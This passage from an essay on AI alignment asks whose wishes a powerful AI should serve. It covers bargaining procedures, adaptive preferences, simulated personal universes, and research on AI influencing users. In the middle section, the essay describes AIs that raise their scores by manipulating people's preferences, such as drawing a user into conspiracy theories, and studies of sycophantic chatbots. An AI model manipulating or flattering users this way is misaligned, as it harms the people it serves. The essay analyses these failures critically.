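The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy has suggested a similar procedure that doesn't require the AI to judge motives. It grew out of a plan for the AI to find a bargain among all living people. The *disagreement point* of a bargain is what each party gets if bargaining fails. Kosoy took this to be everyone's death, assuming that the alternative to a well-aligned AI is one that kills everybody. But a person whom millions want to harm might then get an outcome that was better than death but still bad.

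Kosoy's remedy is a *denosing operator*, which temporarily removes nosy preferences. The whole procedure has five steps:

1. Describe each possible outcome by the experiences that every person has in it, and by everything else that people care about but nobody can observe directly. Call person *i*'s experiences *x*ᵢ, everyone else's *x*₋ᵢ, and the unobserved remainder *y*.
2. Recalculate each person's utility as if everyone else's experiences were already just as that person would like them to be. In symbols, (*D*ᵢ*u*ᵢ)(*x*ᵢ, *x*₋ᵢ, *y*) = max *u*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ, *x*′, *y*), where the maximum is over all the experiences *x*′ that the others could have.
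3. Find a bargain using the recalculated utilities, with everyone's death as the disagreement point.
4. Work out what this bargain is worth to each person by their *original* utility, and make that the new disagreement point.
5. Bargain again from there, using the original utilities.

For Prude and Lewd, we assume that each man's experience is whether he reads the book, and that death is worth 0 to both. Reading the book is worth 3 to Prude if Lewd doesn't read it and 1 if Lewd does. The operator uses the higher value, so reading becomes worth 3 to Prude whatever Lewd does. In the same way, not reading becomes worth 4 to him. For Lewd, reading becomes worth 4 and not reading 3. The table gives Prude's value first.

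| Outcome | Original utilities | Recalculated utilities |
|---|---|---|
| Both read | 1, 4 | 3, 4 |
| Only Prude reads | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Only Lewd reads | 2, 2 | 4, 4 |
| Neither reads | 4, 1 | 4, 3 |

The first bargain is easy, because both men get their highest recalculated value if only Lewd reads. That outcome is worth 2 to each by their original utilities, and it stands if the second bargain fails. Prude would now refuse an outcome in which both read, because he would get only 1. Lewd would also get only 1 if neither read, so he would refuse that. Both gain if only Prude reads, so they agree on that and get 3 each.

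The second bargain lets nosy wishes count again, but only with the consent of the person they concern. For Prude and Lewd, the extra stage changes nothing, because a single bargain on their original utilities would also have given them 3 each. The extra stage matters much more to someone unpopular. Suppose a million people want Victor to suffer. In the first bargain, the operator treats each of them as if Victor were already suffering as much as they could wish, so they gain nothing by pressing for it, and Victor can get a good life. In the second bargain, they can have him suffer only if they offer him something he wants more. The mother can also use the second bargain to give her son half her share, if he will take it.

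Kosoy's procedure also lets people trade concessions. If two people each have something in their lives that disgusts the other, and neither cares much about keeping his own, each will give his up.

The second bargain also has problems. Kosoy intends the procedure, at least as an ideal, to settle the outcome permanently, so Lewd could never go back on the trade unless the bargain had included a way out. A spiteful third person can also block the trade. Suppose Karl will have 5 if the second bargain fails, but only 4 if Prude and Lewd make their trade, because he hates to see them pleased. He can't push either of them below 2, but he won't agree to the trade unless they compensate him for his loss.

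### Copies of people, and people who would wreck the bargain

The operator sets aside wishes about other people's experiences but accepts wishes about one's own as stated. A reader of Kosoy's proposal saw how someone could exploit this. One of Victor's enemies might wish for an experience so detailed that it contains a copy of Victor in agony. Since this is a wish about the enemy's own experience, the first bargain may grant it. The copy is then part of the disagreement point, so even if Victor is horrified, he can't get rid of it unless the enemy agrees. The AI could instead give the copy whatever experiences Victor would want for it. But then someone who wanted to experience Hitler's suffering in full might have to experience Hitler's fantasies coming true.

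The same reader described a man who has finished with his own life and thinks his enemy deserves to suffer. The man asks the AI to make ten billion copies of him and later turn them all into suffering copies of his enemy. In a sense, his request concerns only himself.

Kosoy hoped to deal with copies by treating people as programs. When the operator recalculated the enemy's utility, it would ignore whether the AI was running Victor's program and what the program did. It could then interpret almost anything the enemy saw as Victor's suffering, so the enemy would count as satisfied without any copy. The approach depends on a theory called infra-Bayesian physicalism, and Kosoy admitted that one of the theory's principles created bigger problems than the ones under discussion.

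A wish can also refer to a real person without mentioning his program. Victor's enemy might ask for experiences that include strong evidence that the real Victor is suffering because of this bargain. If the AI can represent that wish, leaving out Victor's program may not block it. If it can't, it will probably also have trouble representing a woman's wish to grow old with her actual husband rather than a perfect imitation. Her problem would at least be temporary, because the second bargain uses people's full wishes.

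Only people who are alive when the AI starts take part in the bargain. The lives of animals, people born later and people the AI creates all belong to *y*, which the operator leaves alone. Someone who cares about battery hens can therefore push for the hens' welfare even in the first bargain, which is an improvement on Dworkin's filter. But a man who wants the AI to create people for him to dominate can push for that too, and Kosoy accepts that this can be bad.

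One person's wishes about *y* could also make the first bargain impossible. Suppose someone sincerely thinks extinction would be best because it would end all suffering. He would prefer the disagreement point to anything the others could propose, so no bargain would be acceptable to everyone. Among eight billion people, there are probably some who think this. Kosoy responds with a stronger operator that also treats *y* as already ideal by that person's standards. The AI couldn't apply it to everyone, because it would then have no basis in anyone's wishes for choosing one *y* over another.

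Someone would therefore have to decide who gets the stronger treatment. The reader pointed out that a test for people too willing to let the bargain fail might catch altruists who fear terrible suffering in the future. He also expected strange moral views to vary more among highly intelligent people, who can reason their way into them, so removing the foolish wouldn't help. Kosoy would accept the stronger treatment for people who would truly choose extinction to prevent suffering, and thinks there are few of them. Those people could fairly complain that Victor, who wants to ruin a baker, keeps his full say over animals and future generations in the first bargain, while they lose theirs for caring too much about suffering.

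## Should the AI grant wishes shaped by hardship or by the AI itself?

Hardship can shape even people's wishes about their own lives, which seem the safest to grant if the AI leaves out every wish about other people. Some people have learned to wish for very little. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options*, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes Jayamma, who worked at a brick kiln in India. The kiln paid women less than men for heavier work and never promoted them. Jayamma's husband spent his wages on himself, so she supported the children and also did all the housework. She didn't protest, because she thought this was how things were and that they wouldn't change. If an AI had asked her what she wanted, she might have asked only for something small, such as thicker gloves.

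### Learning to want less

An *adaptive preference* is a wish that has shrunk or shifted to fit what a person thought was available. The term comes from the social theorist Jon Elster's *Sour grapes* (2016), a chapter of a book first published in 1983. In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. His indifference is a poor reason for giving them to someone else, since he stopped wanting them only because he was sure he couldn't have them. If satisfying wants were all that mattered, though, keeping the grapes from him would do him no harm.

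Sen made the same point about people. Someone who is hungry, homeless and ill may have most of his desires fulfilled if he has learned "to take pleasure in small mercies" (quoted by Ingrid Robeyns in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*).

In a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, Nussbaum met severely malnourished women whose village had no reliable clean water. Before a government programme reached them, they apparently didn't think of themselves as malnourished or of their conditions as unhealthy. Afterwards they protested to the local government and asked for clean water, electricity and a health visitor. An AI that granted their wishes would have done much less for them before the programme than after it, though their needs were the same.

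Taking wishes at face value therefore perpetuates past injustice. If a surgeon's daughter asks for a place at medical school and Jayamma asks for gloves, the AI can give both exactly what they asked for and leave them as unequal as before.

It is harder to say how common this is. Robeyns cites Tania Burchardt's analysis of a long-running study of British people born in 1970. She found that among sixteen-year-olds who could stay in full-time education, past deprivation strongly influenced whether they chose to. But David Clark, writing about development studies, found only limited support for the idea that poor people adapt to their circumstances.

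### Would Jayamma take a better job?

If the AI decided that Jayamma ought to want a promotion and acted on that instead of on her request, it would be doing what Mill forbade. It might also be wrong about her. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* summarises three mistakes about poor women that the philosopher Serene Khader warns outsiders against. Outsiders assume that a woman who is making the best of a bad situation wants that situation. They overlook the trade-offs that other people force on her. And they mistake an unfamiliar way of life for a deprived one. Khader's example of a trade-off is a woman who risks HIV infection because refusing her husband could cost her his income and her physical safety. Teaching her about HIV wouldn't help her much, but money of her own and a safe place to live might.

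Baber (2017), in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, goes further and argues that Jayamma's preferences never shrank. For Baber, a preference is a disposition to choose, not a craving. Jayamma would most like a better job. Failing that, she would rather have her present job without anger than with it. Since she has good reason to think she can't get a better job, she avoids the anger. Baber thinks she would readily take a better job if somebody offered it, just as the fox would take the grapes if they came within reach. In Baber's view, women like Jayamma need more options rather than different preferences.

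This is a good answer for an AI with a duty to provide, because the AI can make the offer and see whether she takes it. Nussbaum's own evidence supports it, since the women in Andhra Pradesh were happy with the changes and wouldn't have gone back.

But the AI can't offer everybody everything, so it needs some idea of which offers matter. Nussbaum would use a list of central capabilities, things everyone should be able to do or have but nobody has to choose. For example, an AI could make schooling available to all adults without making anyone attend. That is much less intrusive than overriding people's wishes, though the list doesn't come from those wishes.

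Some people will refuse the offer. Khader counts a preference as adaptive if it is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, she formed it in conditions that were bad for her flourishing, and she might change it after reflection and in better conditions. Khader wants outsiders to discuss such preferences with the people who have them, but admits that some people may still not prefer to flourish. Bruckner's *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) instead relies on the person's own appraisal, and holds that many adaptive preferences are fully rational. A nun who stopped wanting a family when she took her vows may be glad of the change. Bruckner's test fits the non-interference rule better than Khader's because the AI doesn't need a theory of flourishing to apply it.

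### The wishes people would have if they were informed

The usual fix is to satisfy the wishes people would have if they knew more and thought more clearly. Harsanyi called these wishes people's *true preferences*. He also required the person to be in the state of mind "most conducive to rational choice".

Correcting for missing facts is often harmless. If a man asks for water from a well that the AI knows is contaminated, he will be glad to get clean water instead. The condition about a person's state of mind is much harder to apply. Nussbaum's example is Vasanti, who stayed for years with a husband who beat her. She thought abuse was painful and bad, but also part of a woman's lot, and she was terrified about how she would survive if she left. Most people would say she wasn't in a good state to choose. But if a good state requires freedom from fear and from traditional hierarchy, and a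 sense of one's own worth, the definition already includes a view about how people should live.

Nussbaum also describes a women's organisation in India that shows poor women videos of others like them who are health workers and film-makers. The women who watch gain confidence and try new things. Other videos could teach them to stay indoors and believe they were made for abuse. Both kinds change what women want. We say the first kind corrects their preferences because we think self-respect is good, and Nussbaum doubts that any purely formal test could show that only the first kind does so.

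An AI that served true preferences would do what it predicted altered versions of people would wish, as under coherent extrapolated volition, rather than what people actually wish. Baber's account has the same consequence, because it defines a preference as what a person would choose after due deliberation with all the relevant information. In one of Baber's examples, someone studies Spanish but would have chosen Sanskrit if he had heard of it. If he asked for Spanish lessons, an AI that served his informed preference would teach him Sanskrit instead.

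So somebody has to decide when a wish is informed. If the AI decides, it can overrule any wish by calling it uninformed, and the person can't check, since nobody has ever known all the relevant facts. The AI would do better to mention Sanskrit, ask again, and then teach whichever language the student names, because it would then be granting a wish that somebody actually has. Mill allowed an exception when there was no time to ask. He thought anyone could seize a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge, since the man didn't want to fall into the river.

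Even this procedure gives the AI a good deal of power. It has to choose which facts to mention, in what order, and how warmly to describe them, and a very capable AI would know which answer each choice would lead to.

### When a person's wishes change

Informed wishes can also conflict over time. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. She later tells it to forget that and order her a burger. Both wishes concern only Alice, so the non-interference rule requires the AI to grant both.

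Mill's refusal to enforce a contract into slavery suggests that the AI should obey Alice's later wish, but Alice gave up only burgers, not all her future freedom as a slave does. If the AI always obeyed the latest wish, it couldn't help people keep their resolutions, and many people would want that help. A reasonable compromise would let Alice cancel her instruction with a day's notice, which would allow her to change her mind but stop her from giving in to a brief craving. The designers would have to choose the length of the notice, since Alice would want a different length at breakfast than at midnight.

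A second example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is harder. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it doesn't make him happy. His AI could motivate him to become one, but he would hate being one. If the AI serves his present wish, it will keep encouraging him to write for the rest of his life, although he will be miserable throughout. To serve his later wish instead, it must refuse what he wants most today because it predicts he will hate being a poet.

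With children, the AI can't avoid the problem by leaving their wishes alone, because a child's wishes will change whatever happens, and the adults around her will cause much of that change. If the AI treated a six-year-old's present wishes as final, she might never learn to read. If it tried to satisfy the adult she would become, it could succeed by bringing up someone who was easy to please. A guardian therefore has to decide what she should learn to want, and the rule gives no guidance on that. The difficulty doesn't end at a fixed age either. Burchardt's sixteen-year-olds were nearly old enough that Mill would have left them to make their own choices, but their upbringing was still affecting whether they stayed at school.

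### Making wishes easier to satisfy

An AI could also shape people's wishes, as hardship shaped Jayamma's. If its designers score it on how many wishes it satisfies, it can raise its score by giving people more of what they want or by getting them to want what it can easily give. In another version of Carroll and colleagues' example, the AI learns that soothing Alice's worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. She ends up eating badly and is truly satisfied, though this outcome would have horrified her at the start.

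Carroll and colleagues study this by extending a standard model of decision-making, the *Markov decision process*. In the standard model, the AI takes an action *a* in a state of the world *s*, which leads to a new state *s*′ and a score *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′). The AI tries to maximize its total score. The extended model adds the person's cognitive state, θ, which covers anything that affects how he judges what happens, such as his preferences, beliefs and emotions. The score becomes *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′; θ), so the same event can score well or badly depending on θ. The AI's action affects the next θ as well as the next *s*.

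In their main example, the AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing at each step. He doesn't want to see them at first, so the first showing scores −100. But it also makes him a believer, who scores each further showing at 100. If the AI stops, he returns to his original view. Suppose doing nothing scores 0. If the AI shows him the theories at all *n* steps, and Bob judges each step as he feels at the time, the total is −100 + 100(*n* − 1), which is 0 over two steps, 100 over three and 800 over ten. An AI maximizing this total over three or more steps will therefore make Bob a believer, against the wishes he had when it started.

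Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which of a person's wishes should count. The table shows how five of them would treat Bob.

| Whose judgement counts | What the AI does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | Shows him the theories, given three steps or more | It gains by changing him |
| Bob's at the end | Shows him the theories, even with only one step | His earlier objections count for nothing |
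| Bob's at the start | Leaves him alone | If he had started as a believer, it would keep him one |
| What Bob's would have been without the AI | Leaves him alone | It can't help him become wiser than he would have become alone |
| Every Bob's, since none may do worse than if the AI did nothing | Leaves him alone | It often permits nothing at all |

The last row applies the idea of a Pareto improvement to the different people Bob might become. It fails, as it did with the two zealots, because each Bob objects to what the other wants. Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight approaches either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

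Making the AI plan less far ahead doesn't solve the problem either. It would protect Bob, since converting him becomes worthwhile only from the third step. But clickbait raises a user's satisfaction at once and destroys his trust later, so an AI that ignored the future would have more reason to use it.

The AI also can't tell from the scores whether its influence is bad. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same mathematics can describe a case where the influence looks desirable. Bob's scores would also fit a boy who hates the piano until his teacher makes him practise, and then loves it. Most people would praise the teacher and condemn the AI, but their reasons concern truth, music and what is good for a child, none of which the scores record.

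Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, conclude that preferences can't be the target for a general-purpose assistant. They propose that it instead meet standards for a good assistant, which the people affected would negotiate. A good assistant wouldn't draw a user into a conspiracy theory to improve its ratings. This seems a better target than satisfying wishes, but the AI would sometimes follow the standards instead of a user's wishes.

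### What chatbots do to people's wishes

Carroll and colleagues think that the usual way of training chatbots resembles the second row of the table, because people rate an answer after reading it. Flattery can then earn a high rating. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. Given 2,000 Reddit posts in which readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51 per cent of the time.

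Cheng and colleagues also found that a flattering model can change what people want. They asked 800 people to discuss a quarrel from their own lives with either a flattering or a non-flattering model. After eight exchanges, those who had talked to the flattering model felt about 25 per cent more in the right and were about 10 per cent less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted their model more and were more willing to use it again.

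*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. It randomly assigned them to a flattering, neutral or challenging AI, or to none. Those with an AI discussed personal matters with it every other day. People are normally more inclined to seek advice from friends and family than from an AI. This gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale with the flattering AI than with the neutral one. Satisfaction with real-life social contact was also lower, at 5.51 against 5.70, though people spent as much time with others as before. These effects are small, but they appeared within three weeks.

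In a separate study, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three kinds of AI without labels, and 54.6 per cent chose to continue with the flattering one. Those people said it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to. An AI that followed the non-interference rule would give them what they chose, unless doing so counts as interfering with the friend who never gets an apology.

People can also come to want something because they received it. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, ran two experiments with 1,701 participants. Participants said whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a human or an AI, and were then randomly assigned to talk to one or the other for five minutes. Only those who had chosen the AI rated its support above a human's. But talking to the AI made people more willing to choose it in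 future, even if they had asked for a human. In a 28-day study of 981 people, run with OpenAI, daily conversations shifted preferences from humans towards AI, but only when they became personal.

Shi and colleagues regard this as a gradual turn away from human connection. It could also meet the standard of the informed-preference repair, since people tried something, learned what it was like and revised their view. The experiments can't show which description is right, because that depends on whether wanting human company less is a loss.

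Other evidence is less alarming. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) describes a four-week trial in which researchers assigned people to different kinds of chatbot conversation and found no significant effects on the outcomes they measured. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, but they may have used it more because they were already struggling.

Even asking people what they want can affect the answer. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) found that a conversation with an AI of at most ten minutes moved people's stated values towards personal concerns by 0.31 to 0.43 points on the scale, compared with reading AI material they couldn't reply to. The shift was temporary, and some of it may have come from the extra time people spent reflecting. But an AI that grants wishes usually hears them in a conversation like this, and may act on them before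 the shift wears off.

### Is it interference if the person agrees?

As stated, the non-interference rule doesn't protect Bob, because no one has wished for him to become a believer. The AI changes him on its own initiative. The designers would need another rule about what the AI may do to the person it serves. An obvious one is that it may change people's wishes only with their consent.

It seems right for the AI to help a smoker who asks to stop wanting cigarettes. He wished for the change, and refusing him would be paternalistic. Carroll and colleagues note that their model can't directly represent wishes about how one's own wishes should change, and suggest that adding them might help distinguish legitimate from illegitimate influence.

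People have to consent before the AI influences them, because the influence can itself produce consent. Bob the believer and the contented Alice both approve of what the AI did to them. The AI could check Bob's consent by stopping its influence for a while, since he would return to his original view and could say whether he wanted to start again. This check wouldn't work for a lasting change.

Consent given beforehand can also cover too little. The people who chose the flattering AI wanted to feel understood, and nobody had told them they might come to enjoy their friends' company less. The AI could warn them, much as a doctor explains the side effects of a drug. Derek would be harder to warn, because he already knows poetry may not make him happy and wants to be a poet anyway.

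Suppose that Vasanti, before she left her husband, had asked the AI to help her mind the beatings less. Her wish concerns only her own feelings and interferes with nobody, and a skilled enough AI could grant it. According to Baber, Elster thought it better to give up a desire deliberately than to deceive oneself as the fox did, because the deliberate choice is autonomous. Baber adds that changing one's life is better than adjusting to it, other things being equal, since a person who has stopped yearning for something may still prefer it. So the AI should first offer Vasanti a safe home, an income and protection from her husband. If she understood the offer, turned it down and asked again, the non-interference rule would require the AI to make her content with the marriage. Most people would want the AI to refuse, but to do that it would have to decide that she was wrong about what was good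 for her.

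## Would a separate world for each person remove the conflicts?

Clara and Tom disagree about her extension because they live on the same street. If a very capable AI could give each of them a separate world, Clara could build as high as she liked and Tom could keep his view of the sea. This is probably the strongest form of the non-interference rule. People who share nothing can hardly interfere with one another, so the AI could grant almost any wish.

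### A universe for each person

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019), in *Personal Universes*, divides aligning an AI with everyone into three parts: learning what each person values, combining those values, and building a system that acts on the result. He thinks that combining values is the hardest part, and probably impossible without sacrificing some people's interests, so he proposes to skip it. Each person would live in an *individual simulated universe*, so detailed that nobody inside could tell it from the physical world. An AI would run it and keep adjusting it to suit that person, who could be a king, a slave or a villain there. The universe could be as dangerous or unfair as the person liked.

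Yampolskiy describes two ways a person could enter a separate world. The person's body could stay in the physical world, where robots would look after it while a machine supplied the sights and sounds of the separate one. Or the AI could copy the person's mind into software. A software mind is easier to back up, but it is less clear that it is the same person.

Yampolskiy says that, besides avoiding aggregation, the plan would spare people from compromising on even small details, let them undo things they regretted, and limit the damage from a faulty AI to one universe. The last benefit is weaker if one design of AI runs all eight billion universes, because the same flaw would probably turn up in many of them.

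Yampolskiy also lists weaknesses. Some people might try to sabotage other people's universes, or the physical world that all of them run on. A superintelligent AI would have to act as the operating system and allocate resources. Nobody knows how living in a "fake" world would affect people. It is also hard to measure how well a universe serves its owner. He suggests asking owners again how satisfied they are after they have watched a recording of themselves from outside, or tried other universes. Their answers might reveal that the AI had kept them satisfied by changing them.

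Vanessa Kosoy, who devised the denosing operator, treats a similar idea as a lower bound on what a reasonable bargain among everyone should achieve. The AI would build each person a private utopia, as isolated from the others as that person wanted, and groups who agreed could share one. Kosoy claims only that this future is easy to imagine and far better than extinction, not that it is the best possible.

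### Communities that people can leave

Nozick had a related idea in the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, where he asks the reader to imagine any world to live in, with any inhabitants. Every inhabitant then has the same power to imagine a world and move there. A tyrant's subjects would leave him, so the only worlds that last are those whose inhabitants can't imagine a better one that would also last.

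This limits what anyone can demand. Suppose a violinist's playing is worth 5 units to the other members of her community. If she asks for 8, they are better off without her. If they offer her 3, another community can offer 4 and still gain. In a lasting community she therefore gets about 5, the value of her contribution. By the same reasoning, no community will accept a man whose company nobody enjoys.

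Nozick's practical proposal was a minimal state containing many communities, which could be as strict as a monastery if their members had chosen them and could leave. He admitted that real communities interfere with one another, that moving is expensive, and that people may not know what other communities exist. Simulated worlds would remove most of these difficulties. But members of Nozick's communities have to consider one another because any of them might leave, whereas the owner of a personal universe doesn't need anybody else.

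### Which conflicts disappear?

| Conflict | With separate worlds |
|---|---|
| Clara's extension and Tom's view | Disappears |
| Smoke from 1,000 wood fires | Disappears |
| Marta's need for sunny slopes | Disappears if simulated wine satisfies her |
| The last plot beside the lake | Disappears for Raj, but Ines may want the real lake where her grandparents lived |
| Prude and Lewd | Each reads what he likes, but still minds what the other reads |
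| Raj's wish to be richer than his brother | Remains, unless an invented brother will do |
| Victor's wish that his former wife's bakery fail | Remains, though he may never hear how it is doing |

Giving each person a separate world would be a large improvement, because it would remove quarrels over noise, taste and land, which make up much of ordinary life. The remaining conflicts would mostly be over real people, real places and the resources that run the worlds.

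The available resources would be enormous. Yampolskiy cites an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that the energy in our supercluster of galaxies could support trillions of simulated universes. The economist Robin Hanson, whose figures appear in Econlib's *Robin's Atoms* (2009), says the solar system contains roughly 10⁵⁷ atoms. That is about 10⁴⁷ for each of eight billion people, mostly in the Sun, compared with fewer than 10²⁹ in a human body.

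Hanson argued that growth would use up even this, as it would the Sun's energy. After about 23,000 years of growth at 2 per cent a year, each atom in the galaxy would have to support the equivalent of 10¹⁴⁰ people at today's standard of living. The economist Bryan Caplan replied by imagining a universe containing one person and one very good virtual reality machine, inside which that person is a god. This works well for luxuries, since a simulated palace needn't take much more computing power to run than a simulated shed. But it doesn't help with wishes for computing power itself, because someone who wants to think a million times faster, or live for a trillion years, would use energy that somebody else could have used.

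### Real company and real life

Suppose Hana wants to live in a mountain village with her husband, and he wants to live with her in a city. They can't both have everything they want unless one of them accepts an imitation. Yampolskiy would let people visit one another's universes, or share one if they agreed on a set of values. He accepts that a shared universe would suit each person less well, and adds that they would need the option of a "divorce". Hana and her husband would still have to compromise, though over much less than they do now.

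Conflicts are harder to remove for people whom nobody wants to join. A man may love a woman who never wants to see him again. Kosoy would forbid him to have a simulation of her without her consent, but he could ask for an invented woman with the same laugh and a different name. The AI would have to decide how closely the invented woman could resemble the real one before the real one's consent was needed.

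Better private worlds could also make real company scarcer. *The ELYSIUM Proposal* (Roko, 2024) is a plan for separate utopias. One reader doubted that anyone would spend long with ordinary humans when they could have companions made to suit them. That may be too pessimistic about friendship. But suppose Edith wants only to go on living in her town, with its choir and its Saturday market. If most of her neighbours leave for worlds of their own, she loses both. If non-interference leaves people free to move house, her neighbours haven't interfered with her by leaving, so the AI has to let them go. It could fill the choir with convincing imitations, but Edith wants to be with the people she has been singing with for thirty years.

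Some people also want to live in the real world for its own sake. In the same book as his utopia, Nozick imagined a machine that could give you any experience, such as writing a great novel, while you floated in a tank. He thought most people would refuse it because they want to do things, not just feel as if they were doing them. They may also refuse partly because they dislike giving up the life they know. Someone who learned that he had spent his whole life in such a machine might well ask to stay in it. Either way, an AI that granted wishes could let each person choose.

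Even in a simulated world, though, the AI couldn't always give people what they wanted. Yampolskiy quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who pictures beings in simulated paradises getting whatever they ask for, including a proof that P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems whose answers are easy to check can't be solved quickly. If the conjecture is false, no proof exists, and the AI could only make someone believe they had found one.

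### Wishes about other people's worlds

Yampolskiy says that his plan is better for everyone except people who want others' values to be served less well. Victor is one exception, but kind people and disapproving people are exceptions too, because they also have wishes about worlds they will never see. Kosoy expects most people to care little about what happens far away, though they may pretend to care more. That is probably true of other people's music, but it seems less likely to be true of cruelty or of what happens to a daughter.

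In the essay *Being nicer than Clippy*, Joe Carlsmith imagines a law-abiding, cooperative sect whose members mainly want to make paperclips with their own money. A liberal society would leave them alone, as it leaves stamp collectors alone. But suppose they grow so productive that, without cheating anyone, they end up with most of the universe, while everyone else has a secure and very large "backyard". Carlsmith thinks filling the galaxies with paperclips would be a catastrophic waste, but a different kind of wrong from theft or murder, closer to one country beating another to empty land. So people can still disagree about who should get the rest of the universe even when everyone's own world is safe.

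Roko suggested letting people give up resources to stop things they can't bear. If someone spends resources on running something in his world, anyone else may prevent it by giving up the same amount, and the AI destroys both amounts. Because both sides lose, they have a reason to negotiate.

Thomas Cederborg, replying to Roko, pointed out that this would let a majority destroy everything a minority has. Suppose 100 people have 1 unit each, and 55 of them hate the other 45. The 55 can give up 45 of their units to destroy the minority's 45. That leaves each member of the majority with 10/55 of a unit, or about 0.18. If they have simple tastes, they won't miss the rest. Roko answered that the rules should forbid threats, but the majority in this example just prefers a world without the minority and doesn't threaten anyone.

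### People made to order

Kosoy's sketch of a personal utopia includes having high status and playing an especially important part in events. People who share a world can't all have these, and giving each person a separate world would solve this only if the AI created other people there to be less important.

Yampolskiy suggests that the other inhabitants could be *philosophical zombies*, beings that behave exactly as people do but experience nothing. Raj could then have a thousand poorer brothers without harming anyone. But nobody has a reliable test for whether a simulated person feels anything, and many philosophers think a detailed enough simulation of a human would. The AI could instead play all the parts itself, as a novelist writes dialogue. But to portray a humiliated man convincingly for forty years, it may have to work out what he would think and feel at every moment, and doing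 that in enough detail might amount to creating him.

If the inhabitants can suffer, the non-interference rule has to protect them like anyone else. Carlsmith says a man may not abuse digital minds in his backyard, just as he may not abuse his children in his living room with the blinds drawn. The undo button can also harm the inhabitants. If an owner rewinds his world by ten years because he regrets a marriage, he erases ten years of everyone else's life in it, along with anybody born in that time.

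Inhabitants who like their position are harder to protect. Roko discusses a man who wants to live in a volcano with a harem designed to adore him. Roko thinks this may harm the women even though they consent, but also that a ban would deprive them of lives they would have enjoyed. The non-interference rule ignores the second point, because a woman who never exists has no wishes. Once she exists, the rule does very little for her, because the AI is already granting her every wish. Jayamma may have learned to want less than she could have had, whereas these women would never have wanted more. Roko proposes to rely on informed consent, perhaps with a check on how much of a created person's life is miserable. That would catch the worst cases, but whoever designs a person's wishes also determines what she will consent to.

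Nozick saw this loophole in his own scheme. He ruled out imagining people who by definition most want to live in your world, or who will do whatever a certain person tells them. An AI could follow a similar rule by giving the people it creates the usual variety of human characters and letting them leave. Most of the harem would probably go, and the AI could not promise the man in the volcano adoration from people who were free to withhold it.

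Requiring consent also fails in a variation on the case of Steve that Cederborg puts to Roko. Suppose created minds must enthusiastically agree to exist, and nobody may torture them. Bob wants an ethical AI to build his world, and he believes an ethical AI must punish heretics, including Steve. Bob's AI creates OldSteve, a version of Steve who believes he had a duty to exist and whose own thoughts make him suffer terribly. The AI has broken neither rule, but Steve would be horrified. Roko proposes keeping Bob's AI from knowing that Steve exists. Cederborg replies that this would mean erasing Bob's memories of Steve and every conversation Bob ever had about him, and that a clever AI could still find Steve from the traces he left elsewhere.

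Creating people also upsets the division of resources. Suppose ten people have 10 units each, and one of them, Otto, creates 90 more people. If everyone now has an equal claim, each person gets 1 unit. Otto's world gets 91 of the 100 units, and his nine neighbours each lose nine tenths of what they had. If the newcomers have to live on Otto's original share, the 91 people in his world get about 0.11 units each, and 90 of them are poor because of a choice he made. The AI could let Otto create only as many people as he could supply from his own 10 units with enough to start a separate world each. This seems fair to everyone, but Otto could then create far fewer people than he wished.

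### Children and the right to leave

Children don't choose the world they grow up in either. In an essay that Roko quotes, the writer Scott Alexander imagines an archipelago of communities under one light central government. A child there may not know she can leave, or may believe leaving would betray her family. Alexander would make every child take a class, taught by a representative of the central government, about the other communities and how to ask to move. Nozick similarly worried that children need to know what alternatives exist, but some parents join a community precisely to keep their children from finding out. If the AI lets those parents decide, the child's right to leave may be useless to her by the time she is old enough to exercise it.

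Adults could lose the same right. Yampolskiy thinks people should probably forget that they are in a simulation, so that they don't suffer from the sense that nothing around them is real. But someone who has forgotten the outside world can't ask to return to it. The AI could restore his memory once a year and ask whether he wanted to go back into the simulation. He would spend one uncomfortable day a year deciding, which seems reasonable if it lets him change his mind.

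### What the host would have to do

The AI that hosted the worlds would have to watch what happened inside them, to check that parents weren't hiding the exit and that owners weren't torturing anyone. Roko argues that separation reduces the need for police, since most conflicts arise between people who live close together. That is true of conflicts between owners, but a servant created inside an owner's world has no neighbours who would notice if he were tortured. The host would also have to be able to defeat any AI working for an owner, including Bob's.

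Even if the host never used this power against anyone who kept the rules, political philosophers in the *republican* tradition (unrelated to the American party) would object to the host having it. *Digital Domination* (2025) gives their usual example, a slave whose kind master never interferes but could at any moment. The slave is unfree even though nobody is frustrating his wishes. Interference can also happen without this kind of unfreedom, as when a passenger on the Metro unknowingly takes a stranger's favourite seat.

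Philip Pettit, the leading modern republican, says one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices. Power is arbitrary if nothing forces its holder to follow the interests of the people affected, as they see them. A government can tax its citizens without dominating them if they can effectively contest what it does. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that no such check would work on a superintelligent AI. The final check on a government is that its citizens can overthrow it. People couldn't overthrow the AI, so they would be in the position of well-treated pets even if it asked what they wanted and listened carefully.

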